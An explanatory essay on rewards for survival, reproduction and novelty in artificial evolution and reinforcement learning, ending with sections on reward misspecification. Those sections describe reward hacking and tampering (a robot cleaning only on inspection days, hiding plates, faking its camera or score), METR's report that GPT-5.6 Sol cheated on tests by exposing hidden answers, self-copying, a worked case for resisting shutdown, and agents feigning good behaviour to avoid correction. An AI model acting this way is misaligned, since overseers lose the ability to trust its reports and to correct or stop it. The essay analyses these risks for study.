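A later system, Avida, offsets the advantage of shorter programs by giving each program energy in proportion to its length. Programs can earn more energy by performing logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how evolution produces complexity. Their programs had only one built-in logic instruction, nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so the programs had to build every other logic function from it.

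| Function | Fewest nand operations needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The hardest function, EQU, returns 1 at each position where its two inputs match and 0 where they differ, so 1100 and 1010 produce 1001. A program could earn the reward for each function only once in its life, but the rewards multiplied. A program that performed all nine functions received $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times as much energy as a program of the same length that performed none.

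The ancestral program could perform none of the logic functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the function EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent leading to it. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the experimenters reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route.

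The experimenters then varied which functions earned a reward:

- With rewards for all nine functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.
- With no reward for one or two of the simpler functions, it evolved in 124 of 360 populations. There were 36 versions of this treatment, and EQU evolved at least once in every version.
- Another 50 populations could earn a reward only for EQU. The function evolved where simpler functions also earned rewards, and not where it was the only one that did.

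The reward for EQU was the same in every treatment, but the outcome depended on whether any step toward it also helped a program reproduce. In the 23 successful populations, the parent of the first program to perform EQU could already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions. Selection had preserved the code for these functions because they helped programs reproduce, and evolution then reused much of it for EQU. When only EQU is rewarded, a program with most of the necessary code has no advantage over one with none.

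Selection favoured only reproduction in all three treatments, so we can learn more from the results about the world than about the objective. One distant goal can lead to a complicated ability if the world rewards partial progress in several ways. Supporters of a single reward can point out that no particular simpler function was necessary, so nobody had to plan the route, although somebody did have to write the table of nine rewards. A forest might reward partial progress without such a table, since an animal that is slightly better at finding nuts eats slightly more, but it is harder to say how an animal would benefit from having half of a language.

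### A reward for gene copies

Selection in Avida acts only on whole lives. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) wanted a learning algorithm to do what selection does. Earlier researchers had evolved rewards for single learners, but searching for rewards this way is slow, and the best reward keeps changing when other agents are learning too. Abrantes and colleagues' method, Evolution via Evolutionary Reward, avoids the search by rewarding each agent for the copies of its genes in the living population.

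If $k(g^i,g^j)$ is the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common, agent $i$ receives at each step

$$r_t^i=\sum_{j\ \text{alive at}\ t+1}k(g^i,g^j)$$

This sum includes the agent itself. An agent with two identical offspring and no other relatives receives 3 per step. When it dies at time $T$, it receives a final reward for the copies that outlive it:

$$r_{T-1}^i=\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-T}\sum_{j\ \text{alive at}\ t}k(g^i,g^j)$$

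The final reward can favor an agent's death. Suppose an old agent that can no longer reproduce has five steps to live and two identical young relatives. If it lives out its life, the family has three members for five steps and then two, assuming the young keep up their numbers. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted total is about 24.1. If the young eat the old agent now and use its food to raise one more offspring, the family has three members from then on, and the total is 30.

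No animal could sense this reward, and Abrantes and colleagues accept that it is possible only in a simulation, which can supply it from outside. When an agent dies, their algorithm doesn't run the world forward to find the final reward, but estimates it from the values that the agent's surviving relatives expect, weighted by how many genes they share with the agent.

They tested the reward on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each agent sees the 25 squares around it, eats one unit of food per step, and lives for up to 50 steps. It can attack a neighbour, and if the neighbour dies, the attacker takes half of its food. Five unrelated founders start each simulation. In the asexual version, each agent has one gene and its offspring are exact copies, so two agents are either full relatives or strangers. In the sexual version, agents have 32 genes, and each child inherits a random half from each parent,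 which allows 33 degrees of kinship. Neither version has mutations, and the genes are used only to identify an agent's relatives, not to determine how it behaves.

Abrantes and colleagues describe four eras of training in the asexual world. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they gathered enough food to reproduce, but attacked their own growing families. Next they learned to spare relatives, and their average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives eat them. Blocking attacks within one family at this stage made that family smaller, which suggests that the cannibalism helped spread the family's genes. Before the fourth era, blocking such attacks made the family larger.

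Sparing relatives was easier for these agents than for animals, because each agent could see its kinship with any agent in view. It had to learn how to use that information, but not how to recognise kin. The main account of the four eras also describes agents trained with a denser reward than the official one. This reward counted the food that relatives collected at each step, because a family that forages badly may take a while to lose any members. Although the simulation could count genes perfectly, the experimenters found it useful to add this more immediate reward, which is similar to the taste of sugar for animals. The same eras appeared with the official reward, but less smoothly, since some families fell behind and disrupted the others as they caught up.

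Abrantes and colleagues also used the asexual world to compare their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that scores networks over whole trials. Both methods used the official reward or a count of family members, with the same small network and 20 processors each. The learning agents had larger populations, longer lives and more births than the CMA-ES agents. The CMA-ES families moved across the map in a diagonal line, which let the food behind them grow back but left them vulnerable to rivals. When the experimenters put the best two families from each method in one world, the learning agents consistently drove the CMA-ES families to extinction.

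That contest is better evidence than the population sizes, because fitter variants can spread even while a population shrinks, as the tall trees did. But CMA-ES was a weak opponent. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that it wasn't designed for worlds where the other agents are also learning. In this setting, the comparison supports learning from each step over scoring whole trials, but it doesn't show what either method could eventually achieve.

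In the world with sexual reproduction, agents had to approach strangers to mate, but strangers often attacked them. The agents seem to have solved this problem by gathering in one part of the map when they became fertile. They were also trained on the denser reward, and all shared one policy.

A reward for gene copies, like a count of expected offspring, can be misleading when conditions fluctuate. Abrantes and colleagues suggest replacing the reward with the logarithm of its growth from one step to the next, but leave this for later work.

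### Cooperation by degrees

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, doubt that Abrantes and colleagues clearly showed anything beyond rivalry between teams. They began with a simpler setting to study partial kinship. Each agent has a string of genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by $h$, the fraction of genes they share:

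$$r_i^*=r_i+\sum_{j\ne i}h(g_i,g_j)\,r_j$$

Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Mutual cooperation then pays 2 each, and mutual defection pays nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, while the cooperator loses 1. If the players have genes 1111 and 1110, their similarity is 3/4, and each player's reward becomes:

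| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Defect | 2.25 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 1.25 in both columns. In general, cooperating adds $hb-c$ to the reward, where $b$ is the benefit to the other player and $c$ is the cost, so it is better when $hb>c$. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness.

Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 agents, one for every possible string of six genes with two variants each. Each agent repeatedly played every agent, including itself. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see one another's genes, so each had to learn separately how to treat each opponent. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above $c/b$ and to defect against the rest. For example, if the benefit is twice the cost, an agent should cooperate with the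 22 agents, including itself, that share at least four of its six genes. Without the shared reward, all the agents defected.

This confirms that simple learners can find the behaviour the reward favours, but the rule was already built into the reward. Similarity also differs somewhat from relatedness, which biologists measure against the population average. Two agents picked at random from these 64 share half their genes on average, without any common ancestor. By the biologists' measure they are unrelated, and selection would not favour costly help between them. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, however, Rosseau and colleagues' reward would favour cooperation between them.

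In another experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. Eight groups of eight genetically identical agents played mainly within their own groups. They cooperated more when there were fewer links between groups, as biologists would expect of animals that stay near their birthplace. Some cooperation appeared even without the shared reward.

Rosseau and colleagues propose moving to Neural MMO, a game world in which agents gather food and water and can fight. There they would compare three rewards:

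- Longevity. An agent earns 1 for each step on which at least one copy of its genotype is alive, plus a share for each similar genotype.
- Replication. It earns 1 for each birth and loses 1 for each death, weighted by similarity.
- A combined reward. It earns the similarity of every living agent at each step, as in Abrantes and colleagues' formula.

These three rewards could lead to different behaviour. For a stable family of 1,000 identical agents with no other relatives, the longevity reward is 1 per step, the replication reward averages zero, and the combined reward is 1,000 per step. Longevity is the only one of the three under which a single well-protected survivor does as well as a large family.

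They also expect alliances that don't divide agents into separate teams. If agent A shares 60 per cent of its genes with each of B and C, which share only 20 per cent with each other, A might make peace between them or help one destroy the other. They predict an arms race of increasingly complex strategies. None of this has been tested, and their experiments allowed only two possible moves.

### Searching for novelty

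The researchers discussed so far disagreed about how to reward reproduction, but all kept it as the goal. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed dropping the goal. Their method, novelty search, breeds from the individuals whose behaviour differs most from the behaviour the search has already found.

They tried it on simulated robots in mazes, where the case for it is easy to see. A maze might have its exit just behind a wall, reachable only by a long detour. A search that favours robots that finish close to the exit will fill up with robots pressed against the wall. It will discard a robot that starts along the detour, because that robot finishes further away. The score is deceptive because reaching a high score requires passing through lower ones first.

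Novelty search might instead score a robot by its average distance from the three nearest places where earlier robots finished. Once several robots have finished at the wall, another that finishes there might be 0, 1 and 1 squares from those places and score 0.67. One that starts along the detour might finish 5, 5 and 6 squares away and score 5.33. The search therefore spreads into the rest of the maze and may reach the exit, even though the score doesn't reward robots for getting closer to it.

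Novelty search has no fixed target, but it still maximises a single number, which it uses to rank robots, so novelty is arguably an objective too. Hamidi and Deacon distinguish a search that converges on an end point from one that moves away from the places it has already visited. The difference is real, because no final state counts as success in novelty search and a robot's score depends on what earlier robots did. A robot that scores highly today would score badly after twenty others had done the same thing.

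Rewarding novelty also requires the designer to choose what counts as different. Final position works well in a maze because there are few places to finish and one of them is the exit. If the designer also measured how a robot wobbled on the way, the robot could keep earning rewards by wobbling in new ways against the same wall. Ten measurements with ten levels each would allow 10 billion kinds of behaviour, few of them useful.

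Hamidi and Deacon describe two ways to limit this. A minimal criterion treats survival as a threshold, so any individual that passes some test, such as finishing with charge in its battery, can reproduce regardless of how well it passes. Quality-diversity algorithms divide behaviours into niches and keep the best performer in each, so a slow climber doesn't have to compete with a fast runner. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution needs both to improve fitness, which solves problems that are already well defined, and to produce diversity, which can turn up solutions to problems that nobody has formulated.

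### Evolving the rewards themselves

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a system that varies goals, unlike novelty search, which varies behaviour. The system maintains a population of reward programs, each with a policy trained to maximise it. In every generation, it tests every policy on every reward. A reward survives only if its own policy scores higher on it than every other policy in the population and higher than random behaviour.

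The table gives an invented example with three rewards for a simulated animal. The scores range from 0 for the worst policy on each reward to 1 for the best.

| Policy trained for | Score for running | Score for jumping | Score for long strides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jumping | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long strides | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The reward for long strides is dropped because the running policy scores higher on it than the policy trained for it. This comparison removes rewards that are too hard to learn or that lead to nothing new. A language model then reads the whole table, chooses which of the remaining rewards to build on, and describes how to change them. The same kind of model, given a different prompt, writes the new reward programs.

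Bolouri and colleagues tested *Habitats* in a world where agents arrange cards, and with three simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". They compared it with generating new rewards from scratch and with altering surviving rewards without an overall plan. Their measure of diversity is 0 when all policies have the same pattern of scores across the rewards, and higher when the patterns differ. Diversity in the final populations averaged 0.38 for *Habitats*, 0.22 for unplanned changes and 0.16 for rewards made from scratch. Policies were about equally good at their own rewards under *Habitats* and unplanned changes. One cheetah learned to gallop backwards, while others crawled or jumped on the spot.

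These diversity scores are hard to compare, because each method's policies are scored on rewards from that same method. A better test used ten card tasks fixed before evolution began. For each method, the experimenters trained a controller to switch between 15 of its policies. After 10,000 attempts, the controller with the *Habitats* policies beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 attempts in about 62 per cent of comparisons. The controllers for the other two methods won 53 and 47 per cent. The policies were therefore useful for goals that had played no part in producing them, though there were only three runs and the 10,000 attempts don't include the evolution of the policies.

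*Habitats* applies survival to rewards rather than to agents that live and reproduce in a world, and its range of goals depends on a language model trained on human writing. In the card world, the strongest of three language models produced more than twice as much diversity as the weakest result. Running the system for longer made less difference. When Bolouri and colleagues doubled the number of generations there, average skill hardly changed. They accept that their worlds and the length of their experiments rule out any claim of unbounded evolution.

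### What continued growth requires

Together, these systems produced parasites, logic functions, cooperation among kin, self-sacrifice and several galloping gaits. None produced anything close to general intelligence.

The limit in Avida depended on which functions were rewarded. EQU was too distant a goal when it was the only function rewarded. When all nine functions were rewarded, the most common program at the end of the closely studied run could perform every one, so further logic would have earned it nothing. *Evolution of biological complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) defines a genome's complexity as the amount of information it stores about its environment. By this definition, a simple, fixed environment limits how complex a genome can become.

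Abrantes and colleagues call a world open-ended if it never ends and adaptable replicators compete in it for a limited resource. Their grid meets this definition, but it has only one kind of food and ten possible actions. Without mutations, a family that dies out never returns, so an asexual world that ran for long enough would end with only one family. More computing power would probably not have changed much there, though nobody tested this. Computing power did limit the comparison with CMA-ES, which slows down so sharply as networks grow that the comparison had to use a network about a tenth the size of the larger one.

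Other definitions of open-endedness require that a system keep producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could do this forever without getting better at anything. Their definition instead asks how much an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of reward. They study bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment does not change. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for action $A$, the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is

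$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here $I(\theta;A)$ is the information that the choice of action contains about the environment, and the formula gives the minimum needed to reach a given level of reward. Suppose there are eight levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. An agent that knows nothing about the levers gets 1/8 on average, so that level needs 0 bits. Getting 1 every time requires knowing which lever gives the reward, which takes 3 bits, and more information can't increase the reward further.

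By this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can keep reaching rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. An environment with a finite number of actions is not open-ended, because picking one of $n$ actions never takes more than $\log_2 n$ bits. Having infinitely many actions isn't enough either. If the actions are unrelated to one another, the average bit-equivalent grows at most with the logarithm of the number of tries, reaching about 20 bits after a million tries.

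Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is an endless row of switches. The agent can turn on any finite number of them at once and receives the sum of their values. The values average −1, but about one switch in six has a positive value. An agent that turned on 100 switches blindly would receive −100 on average, while one that knew all 100 values would turn on only those with positive values and receive about 8.3 on average. Unlike the values of separate levers, the switches' values add up, so what the agent learns about one switch stays useful as it learns about others. The simpler functions in Avida were useful for a similar reason.

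The agent also has to expand what it is trying to learn. If it considers only the first 100 switches, it can never use more than 100 bits. If it tries to learn about all of them at once, as a standard method called Thompson sampling does, it keeps trying untested switches from an endless supply, and its expected reward falls without limit. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it starts with a few switches and adds more on a suitable schedule, which someone still has to choose.

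Their result is partly encouraging for survival as a goal. They show that the environment remains open-ended even if the agent receives only success or failure, with a chance of success that rises with the sum of the switches. A reward with a ceiling can therefore require unlimited knowledge. But each improvement is smaller than the last. With a sum of 8.3, the agent fails about once in 4,000 attempts, and with twice that sum it fails less than once in 10 million. An animal that was already this safe would gain almost nothing from learning more, so natural selection for further learning would be very weak.

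Rivals can prevent this by improving too. If hawks become better hunters, a vole's chance of survival falls again, and new knowledge can help it survive. This is why Rosseau and colleagues expect so much from an arms race. But rivals can also repeat themselves, with each side returning to old tricks once the other has lost its defence against them. Zhu and Van Roy's definition can't yet distinguish this repetition from continued improvement, because it doesn't cover environments that change or respond to an agent's earlier actions.

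## Specifying a reward in an open environment

Even in an environment where agents must keep acquiring new knowledge, someone has to specify the reward. This is fairly easy in a simulation, where the experimenter can count gene copies exactly, and much harder outside one. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrast closed problems, which have one precisely defined reward, with open-ended problems, which have many seemingly ill-defined ones. They acknowledge that agents trained in simulators, including AlphaZero, did not move on to open-ended problems.

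The reward in Go works because a short rule decides who won any finished game, even though the board allows more positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Winning is also exactly what the designers want, and no move can change how the program counts the stones. An open environment, where nobody can list all the situations and possible actions in advance, has none of these advantages.

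Silver and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent for collecting pebbles would produce much the same abilities as rewarding it for finding food. If they are right, a designer who specifies the wrong reward would still get an agent as intelligent as planned, but it would use its intelligence for a goal the designer didn't intend.

### A cleaning robot and its inspector

Suppose a robot cleans a house, and on one day in ten, picked at random, its owner comes home early to check its work. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the house looks clean and 0 if it doesn't.

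Someone who rewards a cleaning robot for passing an inspection may be thinking only of dust and dirty plates. The robot will also come across a wedding ring on the carpet, an unfinished jigsaw and a cat asleep in the laundry basket, and it could throw them all in the bin and still pass. The designer can add a penalty for lost rings, but only after thinking of the problem or losing a ring. The difficulty is that nobody knows a short rule that correctly scores every situation in a house. Go has such a rule, even though it has more positions than anyone could list.

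Experts have the same difficulty with narrower tasks. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to the rewards in published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how experts design rewards by trial and error, which probably contributes to such flaws. A reward that matches the real aim exactly is often too sparse to learn from easily, so experts substitute more frequent rewards, any of which could encourage the wrong behavior.

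A reward can also fail because the agent gets better at earning it. Suppose the robot loses 0.05 of reward for each day it cleans, to discourage it from wasting electricity. Over ten days with one inspection, a robot that cleans every day earns $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, and one that never cleans earns nothing. A robot that cannot predict inspections should clean every day, which is what the owner wants. But a cleverer robot might notice that her car leaves later on inspection mornings. If it cleans only on those days, it earns $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$ and leaves the house dirty on the other nine days.

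The reward was adequate for the weaker robot but became inadequate when the robot improved. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments with the same pattern, in which the measured and intended rewards rose together at first, then the intended reward suddenly collapsed while the measured one kept rising. The paper also cites a study that deliberately gave agents imperfect rewards in nine settings. In five of them, maximising the imperfect reward led to reward hacking, meaning a high score that defeated the purpose of the reward.

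Finally, the robot can interfere with the inspection because it takes place inside the house. The robot could hide dirty plates in a cupboard or remove the bulb from the dirtiest room. If the owner inspects by camera, it could hold a photograph of a clean kitchen in front of the lens. If it can reach the computer that stores its scores, it could give itself a 1 every day and earn 10 in ten days without cleaning. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that placed itself between a camera and the object it was meant to grasp, causing the system to compute its reward incorrectly.

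Researchers call interference with the source of the reward "reward tampering". In principle, a designer can penalise every form of it if the state that determines the reward includes the tampering's effects. But if a household robot's reward depends on a camera, for example, someone has to record whether the robot has touched the camera, and the robot might be able to tamper with that record too.

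### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse and colleagues ask when raising a proxy reward could never make things worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

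If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when one is truly better.

Their example is also a cleaning robot, with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, but the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans or skips each room, this proxy is unhackable, because skipping a rewarded room loses at least as much true value as cleaning the kitchen can add. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although two clean rooms are worth more than one.

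A proxy that ignores small differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The proxies in these examples are unhackable only because the robot has just a few policies. In the house where each room is worth 1, the proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with any probability.

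| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic with probability 0.5 and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean the attic with probability 0.4 and the kitchen always | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The policy with the higher proxy return is now much worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable, meaning that no such reversal is possible, only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A useful proxy that is also unhackable must therefore reproduce the true ranking exactly.

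The reason is geometrical. As in the tea and coffee example, a policy's value is the sum of its discounted action counts, each multiplied by a reward. If we place the policies on a map according to these counts, each reward is an even slope across the map. If the true reward rises to the north and the proxy to the north-east, a step east and slightly south raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step exists unless both slopes rise in the same direction or one of them is flat. An agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can take a small step in any direction, including this one.

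For any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, does not help, because both sets still leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues accept. A proxy counts as hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely an agent is to find them. For example, a reward for washing dishes gives no credit to a policy that solves climate change, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Their proof covers only finite worlds and Markov rewards. The theorem means that designers can hardly ever get a guarantee against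 hacking from the reward itself, though it doesn't predict that agents will hack their rewards. Designers have to limit which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises, or test the finished policy before using it.

### A measurement that cheating spoiled

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. By June 2026, reward hacking was frequent enough in one leading model to spoil a measurement of its abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure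 it*.

METR counts as cheating any improvement in score that comes from exploiting bugs in the test environment or from methods that the task forbids. Some of the model's attempts exposed hidden tests or expected answers. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard software for running agents. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

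| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Based on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI supplied, METR believed that the model was not significantly more capable than its best rivals.

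A time horizon is a proxy for ability, and here the model's success at passing tests did not reflect its skill at the work. METR did not study the model's training, so the result does not show how the model acquired the habit of cheating. Training that rewards code for passing tests would be an obvious cause, but METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

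METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, and that OpenAI had detected other incidents internally and reported them. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a long run of perfect inspections could mean that the cleaning robot always keeps the house clean, or that it knows when its owner is coming. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

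### Survival and copying as a way round

Rewarding survival or reproduction seems to avoid these problems, because the designer does not need a list of rings and jigsaws. Selection can even work without a score, as it did in Tierra, so there is no record for a program to falsify.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests this kind of selection on very small controllers that steer a simulated body around a dish. Each controller has a limited time to run, and its clock ticks twenty times more slowly near food. When its time is up, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen controller that is still running takes over the same body. The controllers receive no reward and cannot observe how much time they have left.

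In the first world, an outside signal already pushed the body roughly towards the food, and the controllers had sensors they could use to get closer. Selection produced a simpler controller that did not use the sensors and pushed constantly backward, which kept the body too slow to turn. Combined with the outside signal, this push held the body just inside the feeding area. A hand-built controller that used the sensors performed better.

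By the standard of persistence, the push was not a failure, because it only went against an expectation that Shkolnikov had not built into the world. He changed the set-up so that the trick stopped working, much as designers do when a reward is hacked. In the new world the outside signal was out of date, and the controllers evolved to use their sensors. The share of time they spent near food rose from about 3 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent.

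Shkolnikov also had to decide what counted as a lifetime, how a copy could differ from its original, and that the body would carry on from one controller to the next. Such questions have fairly clear answers for animals, but not for programs. If the cleaning robot runs on a neural network and its maker updates the network overnight, it is unclear whether the update ends one lifetime and starts another.

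| What has to survive | The overnight update | A copy on another machine |
|---|---|---|
| This running program | Counts as death | Makes no difference |
| These exact network parameters | Counts as death | Keeps the robot "alive" |
| Any version descended from them | Counts as survival | Keeps the robot "alive" |

A robot rewarded for keeping the same program running has a reason to avoid maintenance. If its exact parameters must survive, it also has a reason to avoid learning, which changes them. If any descendant counts as survival, copying itself to as many machines as possible makes survival more likely. A reward for reproduction requires further decisions, such as whether a stored copy counts when nobody runs it. If it does, the robot can earn a high reward by filling a disk with copies of itself.

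None of these definitions includes keeping the house clean. *Scalar reward is not enough* adds that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help an engineer design a reward that would make a machine behave like one. The owner could link survival to good work by getting rid of any robot that fails an inspection. But the robot's survival would then depend on an imperfect inspection, and it would have more to gain from deceiving her.

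### Resisting shutdown

A robot rewarded for surviving also has a direct reason to prevent its owner from turning it off. Suppose it receives 1 for each step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.99, so staying on forever is worth 100. Trying to resist shutdown incurs a penalty of 10 and works one time in five. The attempt is worth $0.2 \times 100 - 10 = 10$, so the robot should try. A robot that instead receives 1 for each of three dirty rooms it has left to clean, and nothing afterwards, would gain at most $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ before the same penalty, so it should accept shutdown.

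The comparison changes if the second robot's job never ends. A robot that receives 1 for every step on which the house is clean also loses up to 100 when it is switched off, because it can no longer clean. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. He said that a system with almost any lasting goal has a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary of a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments of the standard kind and for most rewards. "Power" here roughly means the ability to achieve many different goals.

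Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten lasting states, one of which is being off, and someone assigns each state a reward at random. Being off has the highest reward in one case out of ten, and in the other nine the best policy involves staying on.

One objection is that designers do not choose rewards at random. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that any desired behaviour, including behaviour that does not seek power, is optimal under some reward. Such a reward may be hard to find, but the count of ten states is still a poor guide to the rewards people would actually write. A second objection is that the result concerns optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Skalse and colleagues also note that nobody has rigorously shown that power-seeking makes even small errors in a reward catastrophic.

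With an ordinary goal, a designer can sometimes avoid these objections by giving the task an end or making the agent care only about the next hour. This is much harder with a reward for survival, because survival has no natural end point. The designer could reward the agent for surviving only until Friday, but this would remove the long future that was supposed to give it a reason to keep learning.

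### Rewards from measurements and feedback

Silver and Sutton instead propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions. These could include a user's heart rate, exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They argue that training for language models relies too heavily on "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, whereas someone who eats it can report the result. Grounded rewards would also allow an agent to find good strategies that experts underrate.

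Silver and Sutton grant that maximising any one such signal, even if it produced broad intelligence, does not appear to give people an assistant they can steer towards goals of their choice. They propose an adjustable reward, a single number that a neural network computes from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's satisfaction would gradually change how it combines them. The lower level of the system maximises the current reward, and the upper level adjusts that reward to satisfy the user. This has the same structure as the optimal reward problem, with human feedback in place of fitness.

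The cleaning robot's reward might start with readings of dust and bacteria. If the robot vacuums at three in the morning, the owner complains, and the network begins to lower the reward for noise. Silver and Sutton expect such corrections to work for large errors too. An agent told to make paperclips would upset people long before it used up the Earth's resources, and its reward would change in response. They compare this to the way people revise one another's targets when they see someone gaming the targets, but they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

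Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but thinks their proposal for giving such agents acceptable motives would fail. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness could force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a good Spanish exam result in five years could bribe the examiner, or gather money and computers around the world in case they prove useful. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to get approval by threats.

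He argues that adjusting the reward doesn't help if every reward the network could produce would lead a powerful agent to behave badly, because even a clever method of choosing among a hundred signals would have only bad options.

Byrnes accepts that developers can correct rewards today by stopping a misbehaving agent, changing its reward and training it again. He expects this to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while. This stops working when an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction. Just as someone who suspects that the cafeteria will be closed brings lunch from home, an agent that expects its developers to stop it can prepare, for example by appearing to behave well.

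His argument relies on examples, most of which involve agents far more capable than any that exist. It also assumes that such an agent would pursue the measured reward, which is a separate question. The theorem about hackable proxies supports him only in part, because it shows that some bad policy scores well, but not that an agent would find it or that the result would be deadly. Even so, Silver and Sutton have more to prove, because they propose agents with superhuman abilities, and their remedy works only if people notice a problem while they can still correct it. They give reasons to think this will often happen, but that is not enough if a single failure could be irreversible.

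Byrnes may have been too optimistic about the near future. In a discussion below his post, he predicted that AI companies would very soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas. Fourteen months later, METR recorded a high rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol.

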